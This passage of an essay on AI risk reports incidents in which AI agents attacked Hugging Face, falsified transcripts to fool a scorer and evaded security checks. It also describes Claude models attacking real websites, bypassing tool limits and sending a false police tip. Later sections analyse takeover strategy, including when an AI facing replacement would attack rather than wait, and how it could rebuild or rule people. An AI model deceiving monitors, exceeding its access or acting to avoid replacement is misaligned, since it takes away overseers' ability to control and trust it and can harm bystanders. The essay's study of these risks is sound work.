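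Agents also falsified entries in at least 96 transcripts, about 7 per cent. These seemed to be small trials, and whenever agents explained why they wanted to alter their transcripts, they were trying to fool the scorer, not people. They often reasoned about evading automated security checks but rarely about evading people. Wijk and colleagues caution that their searches could have missed more serious cases.

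The attack slowed early on 12 July, when many agents stopped at once. The investigators couldn't establish why. Hugging Face shut out the rest the next day. OpenAI has since said that agents had been using unsanctioned message boards during training since May, and that they continued to compromise its own systems after 13 July. The agreed scope of the investigation excluded both matters, as well as how training had produced the behaviour and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. One reader of the LessWrong version, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, criticised OpenAI for these restrictions and wanted investigators to have the same access and independence as American air-crash investigators.

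### Claude on real websites

Anthropic's models also attacked real targets during tests. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes evaluations in which Claude was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company's website in four runs. In a letter to Congress, Anthropic blamed the configuration error and said the incidents were not "evidence of misaligned goals". It later retreated from the letter. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by the newsletter writer Mowshowitz (2026), reports that Amodei agrees the company could have handled the matter better.

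A model that attacks a website it believes to be imaginary can reasonably be partly excused as having made a factual mistake. That excuse applies less easily to the milder behaviour described in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). In October the company disclosed that Claude had run commands on a server through a basic software flaw, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, reached data that required a token or a fee, and bypassed the limits of its own web-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal and the behaviour much less severe than the earlier attacks.

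IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a local police department a tip about a homicide, claiming to remember somebody "matching the description in the area". It left the name and contact fields blank. It's hard to see what the model could have gained from this.

Anthropic has restricted internet access during testing. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* also describes a new program that monitors tests for escape attempts, blocks them and alerts a person. The company searched recent evaluations that used its own containment software and found no case in which a model had broken through to outside systems, though models had exploited several configuration errors.

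### Goals of their own, or tasks pursued too far

All of this behaviour seems to have begun with work that people had assigned. A student who breaks into a teacher's office to see the marking scheme wants a good mark, not control of the school. On this reading, the agents at Hugging Face were similarly cheating on an assigned task, and a better test would have prevented most of the trouble.

That reading is right about the scale of the ambition but leaves out two things. First, OpenAI wanted to learn how good its models were at hacking, but the agents were trying to pass the test, even by means they recognised as out of bounds. This is misalignment in the ordinary sense, since the developers did not intend that aim. It resembles the squirrel's urge to hoard in Yudkowsky and Soares's argument, because a system rewarded in training for passing tests may learn to pursue the pass itself. OpenAI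 calls the main model in the incident a "highly-persistent internal model", and companies want persistence for long projects.

The other is that nobody had told the agents to help one another, yet some spent their last hours gathering information that only other agents could use, and described this as altruistic. Of everything in the incident, this behavior is the best candidate for an aim that nobody assigned. The agents may have been imitating human teamwork, or training may have taught copies of a model to cooperate, but the investigation did not cover the cause.

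Whichever explanation was right, intruders had Hugging Face's private records and the company had to shut them out. Similarly, a false tip that detectives believed could send them to an innocent person's door even if the model had only been filling in a form.

An agent that wants to pass a test has no reason to continue after it ends, and developers can repair the test, whereas an agent with a lasting aim of its own would have a reason to wait for a better opportunity. This contrast weakens as assignments get longer, because money, access and freedom from interference would be useful to an agent throughout a ten-year task.

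### Agents at work

Companies now sell AI agents widely, and AI developers use them in their own research. Mowshowitz reproduces a list of criticisms of Anthropic, according to which Claude now "leads" 26 per cent of AI development tasks. Amodei replied that this is ordinary business.

A highly capable AI system need not be an agent, but companies and their customers are choosing agents. They are also giving these agents access to other systems, though it is often limited. An agent with its owner's credit card can buy the wrong flight or fall for a fraud long before it could threaten human control of the future.

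### Why the risk was low in July

In August 2026 Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", as the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) points out. In its *Risk Report* (2026), the company argues that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that the misalignment it knows about would do little expected harm, and that severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have escaped notice. If such misalignment did exist, Anthropic considers it only "somewhat likely" that its safeguards would prevent a catastrophe.

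Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined that case for METR. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment was indeed low as of July, mainly because the models had limited capabilities and less because of safeguards or alignment training. Mowshowitz notes that they also questioned the report's methodology. The review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but removed nothing.

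Jurkovic and colleagues, who had more information than the public, were reassured mostly by what the models could not do. This is a problem for the view that people are safe because AI has no goals of its own. A system that outperformed humans at every task would not have those limits, so the main reason for thinking the July models safe would not apply to it. Other reasons might, such as good alignment or a non-agentic design, but someone would have to establish them separately.

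The limits are also shrinking. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but considers it plausible that they had crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. ABC News reports in *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) that Anthropic is developing its AI systems twice as fast as last year.

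### What a clean record could prove

Even a perfect record would have limited value. Suppose that Anthropic had searched all 481 million transcripts for attempts to seize power and found none. If the search could not miss an attempt, and each run was independent of the others, a standard rule of thumb gives an upper limit on the true rate with 95 per cent confidence:

3 / 481,000,000 ≈ 6 in a billion

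It is a poor assumption that AI agents act independently, and a thousand agents that each behave well alone may not do so together. At Hugging Face, more than 90 per cent of the agents active on the message board joined the attack once it was under way, many of them because others were already taking part.

The calculation also applies only to models and situations like those in the transcripts. Carlsmith points out that a system with long-term aims may behave well as long as getting caught would have consequences. No transcript records what a model does when it could take control and expects to succeed, because no model has been in that position. Anthropic's *Risk Report* acknowledges, among other limitations, that capabilities and propensities might change suddenly with scale and that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

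Investigators may also learn less from future incidents. Wijk and colleagues could infer the agents' motives because the agents wrote out their reasoning and made little effort to disguise it, even though they tried to falsify records of their actions. A more capable system might disguise its reasoning too. Cotra, writing in a personal capacity in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, called the incident a major warning shot that might be the last.

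Predictions that behaviour will get worse also lack evidence. Many of the agents that cheated had impossible tasks. A more capable model might recognise a broken test and report it, or it might equally cheat with more skill. The July agents' behaviour is compatible with both outcomes, and which one occurs will depend partly on what developers reward after seeing that behaviour.

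## How much AI systems depend on human labour and infrastructure

Every AI system, including the agents that attacked Hugging Face, runs on computers that people power, cool and repair. An AI system that gained control over people would still have to keep those computers running, so how long it could keep control would depend on how much of that work machines could do without people.

AI systems can currently do almost none of this work alone, although they do a great deal of it with people. Cotra illustrates the difference with farming in a 2026 post on Planned Obsolescence. If nobody could do any farm work, tractors and combine harvesters would sit idle and people would starve, just as their ancestors would have. Losing the machinery would also be a disaster, probably cutting yields by well over 90 per cent, but losing the people would cut them by 100 per cent. Cotra thinks the same is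 true of every major sector of the economy.

### What keeps a model running

When somebody asks a chatbot a question, the answer comes from a data centre. Its most important parts are graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most of the arithmetic in AI. They need electricity, cooling and network links all the time, and somebody has to replace them when they fail. Machines already do much of the routine work at each step:

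| Step | What machines do | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Balance supply and demand from moment to moment | Build and overhaul power plants, supply fuel, repair lines after storms |
| Cooling | Adjust pumps and fans to the temperature | Fix leaks, replace pumps, treat the water |
| Networks | Send traffic around broken links | Replace switches, repair cables |
| Computers | Detect faulty chips and move work elsewhere | Swap the broken parts |
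| Chip factories | Carry silicon wafers between machines and process them | Adjust, clean and repair the machines |
| Mines | Drive trucks and drills at some large sites | Blast rock, maintain vehicles, deal with accidents |
| Transport | Steer ships and move containers at some ports | Crew ships, drive most lorries, load and unload |

Data centres need constant repairs. Hoffman and Smith (2026) note in *Operating Tens of Thousands of GPUs on Hyperscalers* that with more than 10,000 GPUs, even a failure rate of 0.01 per cent means failures every day. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) reports that at the Chinese company Alibaba, 0.057 per cent of the network links between computers and their nearest switch fail each month. At that rate, a data centre with 100,000 such links would lose about two a day.

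Operators keep spare equipment so that their systems can keep running when parts fail. Alibaba connects each computer to two switches, so that one failure doesn't cut it off. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, 2025) used two and a half years of error records from an American supercomputer to estimate that larger systems would need 5 to 20 per cent more capacity to cover GPU failures. Even with spares, somebody eventually has to repair or replace the broken parts.

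Chip factories would be the hardest part to rebuild. AI Impacts describes the supply chain for advanced GPUs as one of the most complicated ever created, with only a few important companies at each step and the steps scattered around the world. Only one company, the Dutch firm ASML, makes the machines that print the finest patterns on the chips.

Nobody seems to have counted how many people today's AI depends on. In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, a 2026 debate with the journalist Timothy B. Lee, Cotra says she wants a detailed map of the people, machines and power plants behind it, and guesses that the map would show tens of millions of people. The total depends on whether it includes those who provide a chip engineer's food, housing and medical care. Robots would need their own factories and repair shops instead.

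### How long the chips last

AI Impacts gives GPUs a life of about five to seven years. To see what this would mean for an AI that could get no new ones, suppose that failures are random, so that an old chip is no more likely to fail tomorrow than a new one. If the mean life is *m* years, then:

share still working after *t* years = e^(−*t*/*m*)

If chips fail at a constant rate and last six years on average, half will have failed after about 4.2 years (6 × ln 2) and 81 per cent after ten.

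Other estimates of chip life differ widely. Princeton CITP's *Lifespan of AI Chips* puts it at one to three years, relying partly on a claim by an unnamed Google architect. The software engineer Goedecke, in *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years*, traced that claim to a screenshot posted by an anonymous investor. The claim probably came from a service that pays industry insiders by the hour to answer questions, which rewards them for sounding sure. Goedecke also notes that Google says it has eight-year-old AI chips running at full load, and that the head of Amazon's cloud business said in February 2026 that it had never retired a server with A100 chips, which Nvidia began making in 2020.

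Better evidence comes from Meta, which trained a model on 16,384 Nvidia H100 GPUs. Over 54 days, faults in the GPUs or their memory interrupted training 220 times. Tom's Hardware calculates that this amounts to an annual failure rate of about 9 per cent, which implies a mean life of about 11 years if every fault destroyed a GPU. Some faults presumably didn't, which would make the mean life longer, though GPUs may also fail more often as they age.

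The longest record of GPU failures is from Titan, an American supercomputer that ran from 2012 to 2019. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, says that Titan's GPUs lasted about 2.8 years on average before failing, and derives a failure rate of 0.3 a year from this. That rate looks much too high for the machine as a whole. It would mean that only about 41 per cent of the GPUs survived three years, but Goedecke cites three-year survival of over 95 per cent for those at the bottom of each cabinet, where the air was coolest. *SSH-Net* (2026) analyses 19,319 of Titan's GPUs and counts 4,220 whose first failure was one of the two main types, so about 78 per cent had no such failure on record.

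| Mean life | Half the chips gone after | Gone after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 2.1 years | 96% |
| 6 years | 4.2 years | 81% |
| 11 years | 7.6 years | 60% |

AI Impacts' estimate is therefore reasonable and perhaps a little pessimistic. Companies often replace chips sooner because newer ones do more work for the same electricity, but an AI with no supply of new chips could keep the old ones, and it might not need many. With a mean life of six years, 1 per cent of the chips would still work after almost 28 years if they did not wear out with age and somebody kept the power on, but electricity would run short long before chips did.

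### Tacit knowledge

Making new chips takes tacit knowledge, which people use in their work but can't easily explain, and which nobody has fully written down. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared, leaving the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might take decades to restart the factories. Thousands of people in Taiwan each have a very specific job, and know things like which settings one particular machine needs to avoid a certain fault. AI Impacts makes the same point about engineers who learn by apprenticeship, and adds that other organisations have found these engineers' expertise hard to copy.

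Cotra answers that companies will train AI on this knowledge because automating the Taiwanese engineer's job is profitable. She adds that future systems may learn well enough to start from the textbooks, do the job badly at first, and work out the rest by trial and error.

The debate's moderator, Clara Collier, thought the profit motive for automating chip factories was obvious, since chips are scarce and efforts to make more in America face a shortage of trained staff. Lee agreed that saving a few thousand salaries is worth something, but doubted that a factory would run much faster without its workers. Cotra replied that the gain would come from building more factories, because TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced AI chips, can't expand fast enough to meet demand. Lee agreed that more factories would be profitable, but suspected that the obstacle to building them is the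 need for expertise that is hard to write down.

Lee's example is harsher than the likely case, because everybody vanishes at once and nobody hands anything over. An AI that had worked beside those engineers for ten years would have many of their settings on record. An AI that outperformed humans at every task would also, by definition, be a better chip engineer than any of them. If "outperform" only means that it could learn the job better than a person could, though, it would still have to learn it, and some of that takes time however clever the learner is. A wafer can spend about three months in an advanced factory. Twenty rounds of trial and error on finished chips, one after another, would take five years. (Engineers can shorten this by testing single steps and running trials side by side.)

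### Self-sufficient AI

In January 2026 Cotra proposed a milestone to replace AGI, a term she thought had become too vague to be useful. She gave 80,000 Hours an example from a conference panel. Seven or eight of the roughly ten panellists expected that by 2030 AI would be able to do everything humans can do, yet eight expected AI to create more jobs than it destroyed over the next ten years.

Her replacement is self-sufficient AI, meaning a population of AI systems, together with their chips, power plants, factories and robots, that could keep making copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. To stay switched on, the systems would need robots to maintain the power supply and the buildings. To multiply, they could at first make their software more efficient, so that more copies fitted on the same chips. After that they would have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers,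 etch the wafers into chips, and build more data centres and power plants. Over longer periods they would also have to find substitutes for scarce materials, cope with pollution from their own industry, and survive rare events such as geomagnetic storms.

AI could outperform humans at every task without being self-sufficient. Cotra stresses that self-sufficiency depends on deployment as well as capability. If people still maintained the power plants because nobody had handed the job over to AI, even a brilliant AI might not be able to build enough robots to replace them in time to save the grid. Cotra expects this delay to be short, because she thinks AI companies and chipmakers would race to automate their own production as soon as they could and would finish within a couple of years.

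She cares about the milestone because AI systems that killed everyone before reaching it would also destroy themselves, although she thinks they might gain control of the world while people still did physical work for them.

In her post on Planned Obsolescence, Cotra sets out a scale on which barely self-sufficient AI comes near the bottom. A sector reaches "adequacy" when machines can produce anything without people, however slowly. It reaches "parity" when losing the AI would slow it down more than losing the people would, and "supremacy" when it would do better without people, as already happens in chess. Cotra expects AI research to pass all three before AI production does. Systems produced by automated research would need far less data to learn mining, electrical engineering or how to control a robot, and the main remaining work would be building enough machines for them to operate.

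### Why Cotra says ten years and Lee says fifty

Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI might exist within five years and is more likely than not within ten. Lee gives it less than a 10 per cent chance within twenty years. His median estimate is fifty years, and he puts the chance that it never happens at 10 or 20 per cent.

Lee and Cotra disagree less about software than these numbers suggest. Lee has said he wouldn't be surprised if AI had the necessary mental abilities within ten years. He expects the delay to come afterwards, with 10 to 20 years between a good prototype of a humanoid robot and 100 million or a billion cheap, easily repaired ones. Cotra told 80,000 Hours that AI will probably beat the best experts at all remote computer work in the early 2030s. She said it could then use human labour to build robots, and might be running the whole chipmaking process within a year or two.

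Lee's expectation comes from watching simpler machines. Six years before the debate, he visited a university where small wheeled robots from Starship delivered lunches. They worked well, and he wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. The company has grown a great deal since, but its robots still aren't everywhere, even though, as far as he can tell, they needed no great breakthrough. But delivering lunches isn't very profitable, and people would have much stronger reasons to automate a chip factory. The comparison better fits duller parts of the supply chain, such as a small mine or a parts warehouse, where automation may not pay for itself.

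Their sharpest technical disagreement is about robots' bodies. Cotra suspects that humanoid robots are not very useful yet mainly because their software is poor, as was true of self-driving cars. Lee thinks the hardware is a long way behind too. Dancing is fairly easy for a robot, but picking something up without crushing it takes exactly the right force, which a human hand judges using a great many touch sensors. Collier suggested that robots might make up for a poor sense of touch with other sensors, just as self-driving cars use radar and laser sensors to make up for cameras that are worse than eyes.

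Tesla's experience with its Optimus robot gives both of them some support. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla ramps Optimus to hundreds a week, but the robots can't generalize*, describes fragile hands, misaligned parts and suppliers whose quality drops at high volume. The software is also a problem. Most of the robots are used for testing, training and data collection, and those in Tesla's factories do specific programmed tasks in supervised areas. A month later Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said the hand was the main hardware difficulty. Fingers have to be soft enough to handle delicate objects but tough enough to survive constant wear, and they can't heal as skin does.

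A robot's durability may matter more than its dexterity. According to Lambert's *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem* (2026), Musk's list of unsolved problems includes keeping the robot from wearing out after a month of use. Tesla eventually wants to build about 20,000 a week, which would keep only about 87,000 robots in service if each lasted a month, but more than ten million if each lasted ten years. Lee says that a robot that has to go back to the factory every week with a seized elbow motor will never make economic sense. He also thinks a cheap, reliable robot with bad hands could still do most jobs if people redesigned other machines to have bigger knobs.

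### The last 1 per cent

People may still do a small part of each job even when robots are good. In many factories, a simple machine bolted to the floor does 90 per cent of a task more cheaply than a humanoid could, and a person carries parts to it. Lee expects this arrangement to spread, with machines doing 95 or 99 per cent of the work and people doing the rest. Each product would then need only a few people, but they would still be essential.

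The remaining 1 per cent is harder to remove than it sounds. Suppose making a chip takes 300 steps, and robots can complete each one without help 99 per cent of the time. Only about 5 per cent of chips would be finished without human help (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). If the robots' success rate at each step rose to 99.99 per cent, about 97 per cent of chips would be. Lee points out that Waymo's self-driving software handled 99 per cent of cases correctly about ten years ago, and that it was very difficult to predict when it would reach 99.99 per cent.

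Cotra asked whether AI might manage much sooner with a small human workforce, who would wear cameras and earpieces and do unskilled jobs as the AI directed them. Lee agreed that this could become possible at least a decade before robots could do everything, if people were willing to put up with it. But he thought it would take tens of millions of people, not the thousand or so that Cotra had suggested. He wasn't confident about the number, but he was sure that thousands would be too few. The remaining jobs are scattered. If a mine in Chile supplies something essential, somebody has to be there when the machinery jams, and somebody else has to crawl under a floor in another country to connect a cable.

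Cotra expects general-purpose robots to take over these scattered jobs. She compares them with language models, which learned coding, conversation and history at around the same time because developers trained them on a very broad range of text, whereas earlier programs each learned one thing. If robots improve in the same way, nobody will have to automate each odd job separately. Lee would therefore take rapid progress in every other kind of robot, but few humanoids, as a sign that people were still essential.

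### How many robots, and how soon

Cotra suggested in the debate that if robots had bodies as good as ours and production were doubling every year, people should extrapolate the trend, as they do for solar panels. If production starts at 10,000 a year and doubles annually, then:

total built after *n* years = 10,000 × (2ⁿ − 1)

The total passes 100 million in the fourteenth year and a billion in the seventeenth.

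The starting figure is already out of date. Counterpoint Research (2026) counted more than 22,000 humanoid robots shipped in the first half of 2026, nearly four times as many as a year earlier. The Russian news site Infox.ru reports in *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (2026) that Counterpoint's total for the first nine months was more than 38,000, including over 16,000 in the third quarter. Another quarter like that would bring the year's total to about 54,000. Other counts differ, perhaps partly because people disagree about which robots are humanoids. Liao (2026), in *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push*, quotes the head of a Chinese industry body who put China's shipments alone at more than 40,000 in the first half of the year.

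If 2026 is the first year and production starts at 50,000, the dates depend mostly on how fast it doubles:

| Production doubles every | Total passes 10 million | 100 million | 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 2030 | 2032 | 2033 |
| 1 year | 2033 | 2036 | 2040 |
| 2 years | 2038 | 2045 | 2052 |
| 3 years | 2043 | 2053 | 2063 |

Starting from 100,000 instead would bring the dates for annual doubling forward by only a year. If production doubled every two years rather than every year, the total would reach a billion robots twelve years later. Cotra's ten years end in 2036, when annual doubling would take the total past 100 million. Lee's fifty years end in 2076, and doubling every four years would take the total past a billion in 2073. Different views on how fast production will grow and how many robots are needed could therefore explain much of the gap between Cotra and Lee.

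Production has recently grown faster than annual doubling. Counterpoint Research expects 2026 shipments to be about three times those of 2025, a doubling roughly every seven months. Forecasters expect growth to slow. IDC's *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (2026) predicts just over 510,000 shipments in 2030, whereas annual doubling from 50,000 would give 800,000. Omdia, another research firm, forecasts that shipments could pass a million a year by the early 2030s (Fortune, 2026), which is close to the pace of annual doubling.

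Lee said that a rapid rise in the number of humanoid robots, even mediocre ones, would be a sign that he was wrong. The rise in 2026 counts against him, but more than 60 per cent of the robots shipped in the first half of the year were for entertainment, research or producing training data. Manufacturing took 13 per cent and warehouses 5 per cent, together about 4,000 robots, and Infox.ru reports that industrial use still consists mainly of pilot projects. Robots performing in amusement parks are some evidence that companies can build robots cheaply, but very little evidence that robots can keep a power station running.

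The table also counts every robot ever built, including those that have broken. Nobody knows how many robots would be enough. Cotra thinks an AI civilisation of reasonable size would need millions of bodies, while Lee suggests 100 million or a billion. If the number doubles every year, it would take only about seven years to grow from ten million to a billion.

### A route without robots

This arithmetic would not apply if AI found another way to act on the physical world. Cotra can imagine superintelligent systems directing people and robots in biology laboratories to produce tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Bacteria show that such machines are physically possible, since they repair themselves, run on common materials and can multiply within hours. An AI that could design and control such machines might never need a billion robots or a chip factory in Taiwan. Cotra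 thinks it is hard to justify giving this a very low probability.

Lee thinks enough smart AI would probably find a way to copy what living cells do, but that it could take decades. Aeroplanes outperform birds in some respects, yet engineers are nowhere near building a machine that flies as efficiently as a bird and can land on a branch. Copying cells may be just as hard. Lee and Cotra disagree about how quickly a mind far beyond ours could discover radically new technology, and figures on robot production can't settle that. Thinking faster would help an AI choose better experiments, but it wouldn't make cells grow faster, and in Cotra's scenario people would do some of the laboratory work.

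## Whether that dependence would prevent a takeover

An AI that killed everyone before it could manage without them would soon lose its electricity, repair crews and supply of chips. Some sceptics conclude that an AI clever enough to win a war against humanity would foresee this and not start one.

AI Impacts makes this case in reply to Yudkowsky, who wrote in 2022 that losing a conflict with a powerful AI would be at least as deadly as everyone on Earth dropping dead within the same second. AI Impacts answers that both sides can lose a conflict, and that in an economy like today's both would lose this one. The argument has four premises:

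1. The AI has goals that extend years into the future.
2. It can achieve them only if it keeps running, or if a successor with the same goals does.
3. It can keep running only with electricity, chips and repairs that people provide.
4. If everyone died, nobody would provide them.

Killing everyone would therefore defeat the AI's own goals. This argument relies on instrumental convergence, which is usually given as a reason to worry about AI. The interest in survival that would lead an AI to resist shutdown would also lead it to protect the people who keep it running. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of opinions about AI risk, records a related argument from a speaker who expects superintelligence to arrive before AI can maintain itself. The speaker argues that if civilisation collapsed at that point, the AI would die out and some humans would survive.

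The second premise has exceptions. If somebody carelessly gave an AI the goal of minimising humanity's future carbon emissions, human extinction would achieve that goal permanently, and the AI would then have no reason to keep running.

### Learning to do without people

The third premise would stop being true if an AI learned to do all the work itself. AI Impacts replies that the AI would have to practise first, or it would be risking its future on untested skills. Robots with hands as good as ours wouldn't be enough, since most people can't run a chip factory.

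Suppose an AI's survival depends on 50 skills it has only read about, each with a 98 per cent chance of working in practice. The chance that all 50 work is about 36 per cent (0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36). The AI could recover from some failures, but not from one that cut off its power.

Practice would improve these odds but would be hard to hide. AI Impacts points out that people could notice an AI making chips or maintaining its own power grid much more easily than they could tell whether it was lying about its goals.

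This warning is unreliable because companies want AI to learn the work. Tom's Hardware's *AI lab offers free plumbing and HVAC repairs across three cities* describes a lab that repairs people's homes for free so that wearable sensors can record the work and robots can learn from it. If an AI ran a chip factory because its owners had asked it to, it would be practising in full view, and nobody would see a reason for alarm. If Cotra is right that companies will race to automate their own production, the dependence could disappear without any AI doing anything suspicious.

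Whether an AI would wait for that depends on how safe it is to wait. Let *p* be its chance of surviving if it attacks now, and *w* its chance of eventually getting what it wants if it waits. An AI that wants the same thing either way does better to attack now only if *p* is greater than *w*. If *p* is 36 per cent and *w* is 80 per cent, it should wait. But if its developers plan to replace it next month, *w* might be only 5 per cent, and attacking now would be the better option. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* suggests that an AI facing shutdown or replacement might accept a high risk of discovery.

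### Starting again from salvage

Some people doubt that an AI would need the whole economy. The researcher Steven Byrnes imagines that everyone dies, leaving behind one chip running an AI as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann, along with a solar panel and two robots that the AI controls remotely. The robots fetch another chip and solar panel from a nearby house, and now there are two such AIs. They build more robots from scavenged parts and mend any that break.

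Solar panels can last 30 years, and Byrnes thinks chips could last for decades if the AI kept them cool and free of dust. The growing population of AI systems could then take as long as it needed to learn to make new chips, perhaps by an easier method than ours. Machines that draw patterns with beams of electrons are far simpler to build than ASML's lithography machines. They are too slow for today's chipmakers, but an AI that didn't need chips quickly could fill huge warehouses with them.

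Gwern Branwen also stresses how much infrastructure an AI would inherit. Hydroelectric and nuclear plants might run for weeks or months without staff, the AI could stockpile energy in advance, and only one site in the world would have to keep working. Branwen doesn't think an AI would choose this plan first, and compares it to chemotherapy, which is not an ideal way to treat cancer.

Critics answered that the power grid would collapse within days, and that robots and panels would wear out without factories to supply spare parts. Byrnes replied that the solar panels in his scenario don't need the grid. Many home solar systems do shut down when the grid fails, but he thinks a resourceful engineer could keep them running with car batteries and wire. One critic then accepted that such an AI could rebuild, though slowly and with difficulty. Another still thought that, even with 10,000 robots,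 the AI would find it hard to last more than a few years and eventually make new chips.

Much of this depends on whether robots could build robots faster than they broke. If each one lasts *L* years on average and builds *b* new ones a year, then the number after *t* years is roughly:

*N*(*t*) = *N*(0) × e^((*b* − 1/*L*)*t*)

Suppose robots last five years and each builds one a year. Two robots would become a million in about 16 years, if there were enough salvaged parts. If the robots lasted only a month, their numbers would shrink unless each built robots at a rate of more than 12 a year. Musk has described this short lifespan as a problem with Tesla's robot. The first two robots could also both break before they finished a third.

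Byrnes also assumes an AI efficient enough to run on a single chip, whereas the largest models today need many chips linked together. His scenario and Branwen's show that some possible AIs might survive after killing everyone. Taking that risk would still be strange for an AI that could let people keep working for a few more years and start with millions of robots instead of two.

### An AI that doesn't plan ahead

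AI Impacts acknowledges that an AI might not have long-term goals. The argument from self-defeat wouldn't apply to such an AI, but the AI would also have less reason to seek control of everything.

An AI's dependence on human infrastructure makes a deliberate takeover less worrying, but it doesn't rule out a disaster that would destroy the AI too. A reckless AI might overrate its ability to rebuild, or do enormous damage during a short task without considering what happens next. People sometimes kill others and then themselves, and AI Impacts accepts that an AI might do something similar. An obedient AI could also serve a person who wanted everybody dead.

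In 2025 the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, studied the separate question of whether a reckless or suicidal AI could kill everyone. Michael Vermeer, who proposed the project, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. His team started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, then tried to disprove it. They examined only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would want to.

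The team considered three routes to human extinction. They found no plausible way for an AI to cause it through nuclear war, but they couldn't rule out engineered pandemics. They thought deliberately heating the planet with powerful greenhouse gases could in principle kill everyone, but The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes them as admitting it was unclear how AI would help do this.

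People are hard to wipe out because there are so many of us in so many places. A disaster that killed 99.99 per cent of humanity would leave more than 800,000 survivors, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. The team concluded that an AI would need four things to succeed:

- the objective of causing extinction;
- control of the physical systems that create the threat;
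- the ability to persuade or deceive people into helping, and to avoid detection;
- the ability to survive and operate without human maintainers.

The last requirement matters because an AI would have to hunt down isolated survivors after most people had died. By then, according to the RAND report, the infrastructure that AI currently depends on "would almost certainly shut down". Even an AI that didn't mind dying would probably die before it had killed everyone. This partly addresses the gap in the self-defeat argument, though an AI that failed to cause extinction could still kill billions.

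Vermeer calls each scenario "immensely challenging" but does not dismiss any of them. He thinks somebody could plausibly create an AI with all four capabilities, perhaps unintentionally.

### Ruling people instead of killing them

Critics of the RAND study objected that its researchers had no reason to expect a superintelligence to limit itself to the three methods they could think of. More importantly, they argued that extinction is the wrong test. Conquerors seldom kill everyone. When Germany bombed Rotterdam in 1940, about 1,150 people died and the Netherlands, a country of nine million, surrendered. An AI that gained control in a similar way could take as long as it liked over what it did next, including causing human extinction.

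*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes the same order of events. Once an AI had subdued resistance, it could rebuild infrastructure under its exclusive control, over periods much longer than a human life.

RAND did not claim in its study that people would stay in charge. Its *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* treats loss of control as a danger in its own right and calls it "increasingly plausible".

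People can rule those they depend on. Kings needed farmers, and dictators need soldiers and clerks. Cotra allows in Planned Obsolescence that AI systems could rule in the same way. A commenter on *The AI Apocalypse Myth*, a popular version of the self-defeat argument, compares humans in that position to livestock. Our dependence on farm animals has made them extremely numerous but hasn't given them any power over us.

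Unlike cattle, people can go on strike against an AI that depends on their work, but this gives them leverage only if enough of them can agree to do it. A utility could disconnect a data centre without blacking out the city around it, if its staff knew which data centre to disconnect and were willing to act. But an AI that needed millions of workers might not need any particular one, so a technician who refused alone could lose their job.

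Doing so would also harm people. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that a hospital or bank that can't function without an AI will be reluctant to switch it off, even if it has the legal right to. They suggest keeping independent fallback systems, human expertise and rehearsed plans for the changeover. Without these, people might give in first during a strike against an AI, because their food deliveries and medical care could stop before the AI's chips did.

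Byrnes compares an AI's rise with that of Joseph Stalin, who came to control Russia without superhuman intelligence. A critic of Byrnes replied that Stalin spent years building alliances and already had a powerful post as General Secretary. This suggests that an AI might take control slowly, and that it would be sensible not to give one a post like Stalin's.

### Intelligence without hands

Germany had an army in the Netherlands in 1940, whereas an AI would start without one. Lee considered this difference decisive in *The AI safety debate is focusing on the wrong threats* (Understanding AI, 2023). He called the belief that a superintelligence could quickly dominate the world "singularism". His own view, which he called "physicalism", is that nobody can control the world without workers, infrastructure and materials, so people should focus on keeping control of these.

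His main example is the atomic bomb. In 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard realised that nuclear fission could power a new kind of weapon. He drafted a letter to President Roosevelt, which Albert Einstein signed, and the resulting Manhattan Project employed tens of thousands of people and cost billions of dollars. When the bombs were ready in 1945, President Truman, not Szilard, decided how to use them. An AI that invented a superweapon would need similar help, and somebody else might likewise control the result.

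Lee also imagines sending a modern weapons expert back 100,000 years to live near a tribe of Neanderthals. The expert would starve or die in a fight long before making a gun, because a gun requires mines, metalworkers and many layers of other tools. Human intelligence became powerful mainly by making large, specialised societies possible.

A reader of Understanding AI cited the European conquest of North America as a counterexample. The reply was that Europeans who arrived without modern tools or weapons would have needed decades to make them from scratch.

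An AI, however, would start in an economy that already has factories, couriers and bank transfers. A time traveller who arrived in Amsterdam today with a large bank account could buy many things without knowing how to make them. The atomic bomb is therefore the better comparison, and it partly supports Lee's opponents too. Szilard's idea and one letter were enough to start an enormous project, though he had no control over how it ended.

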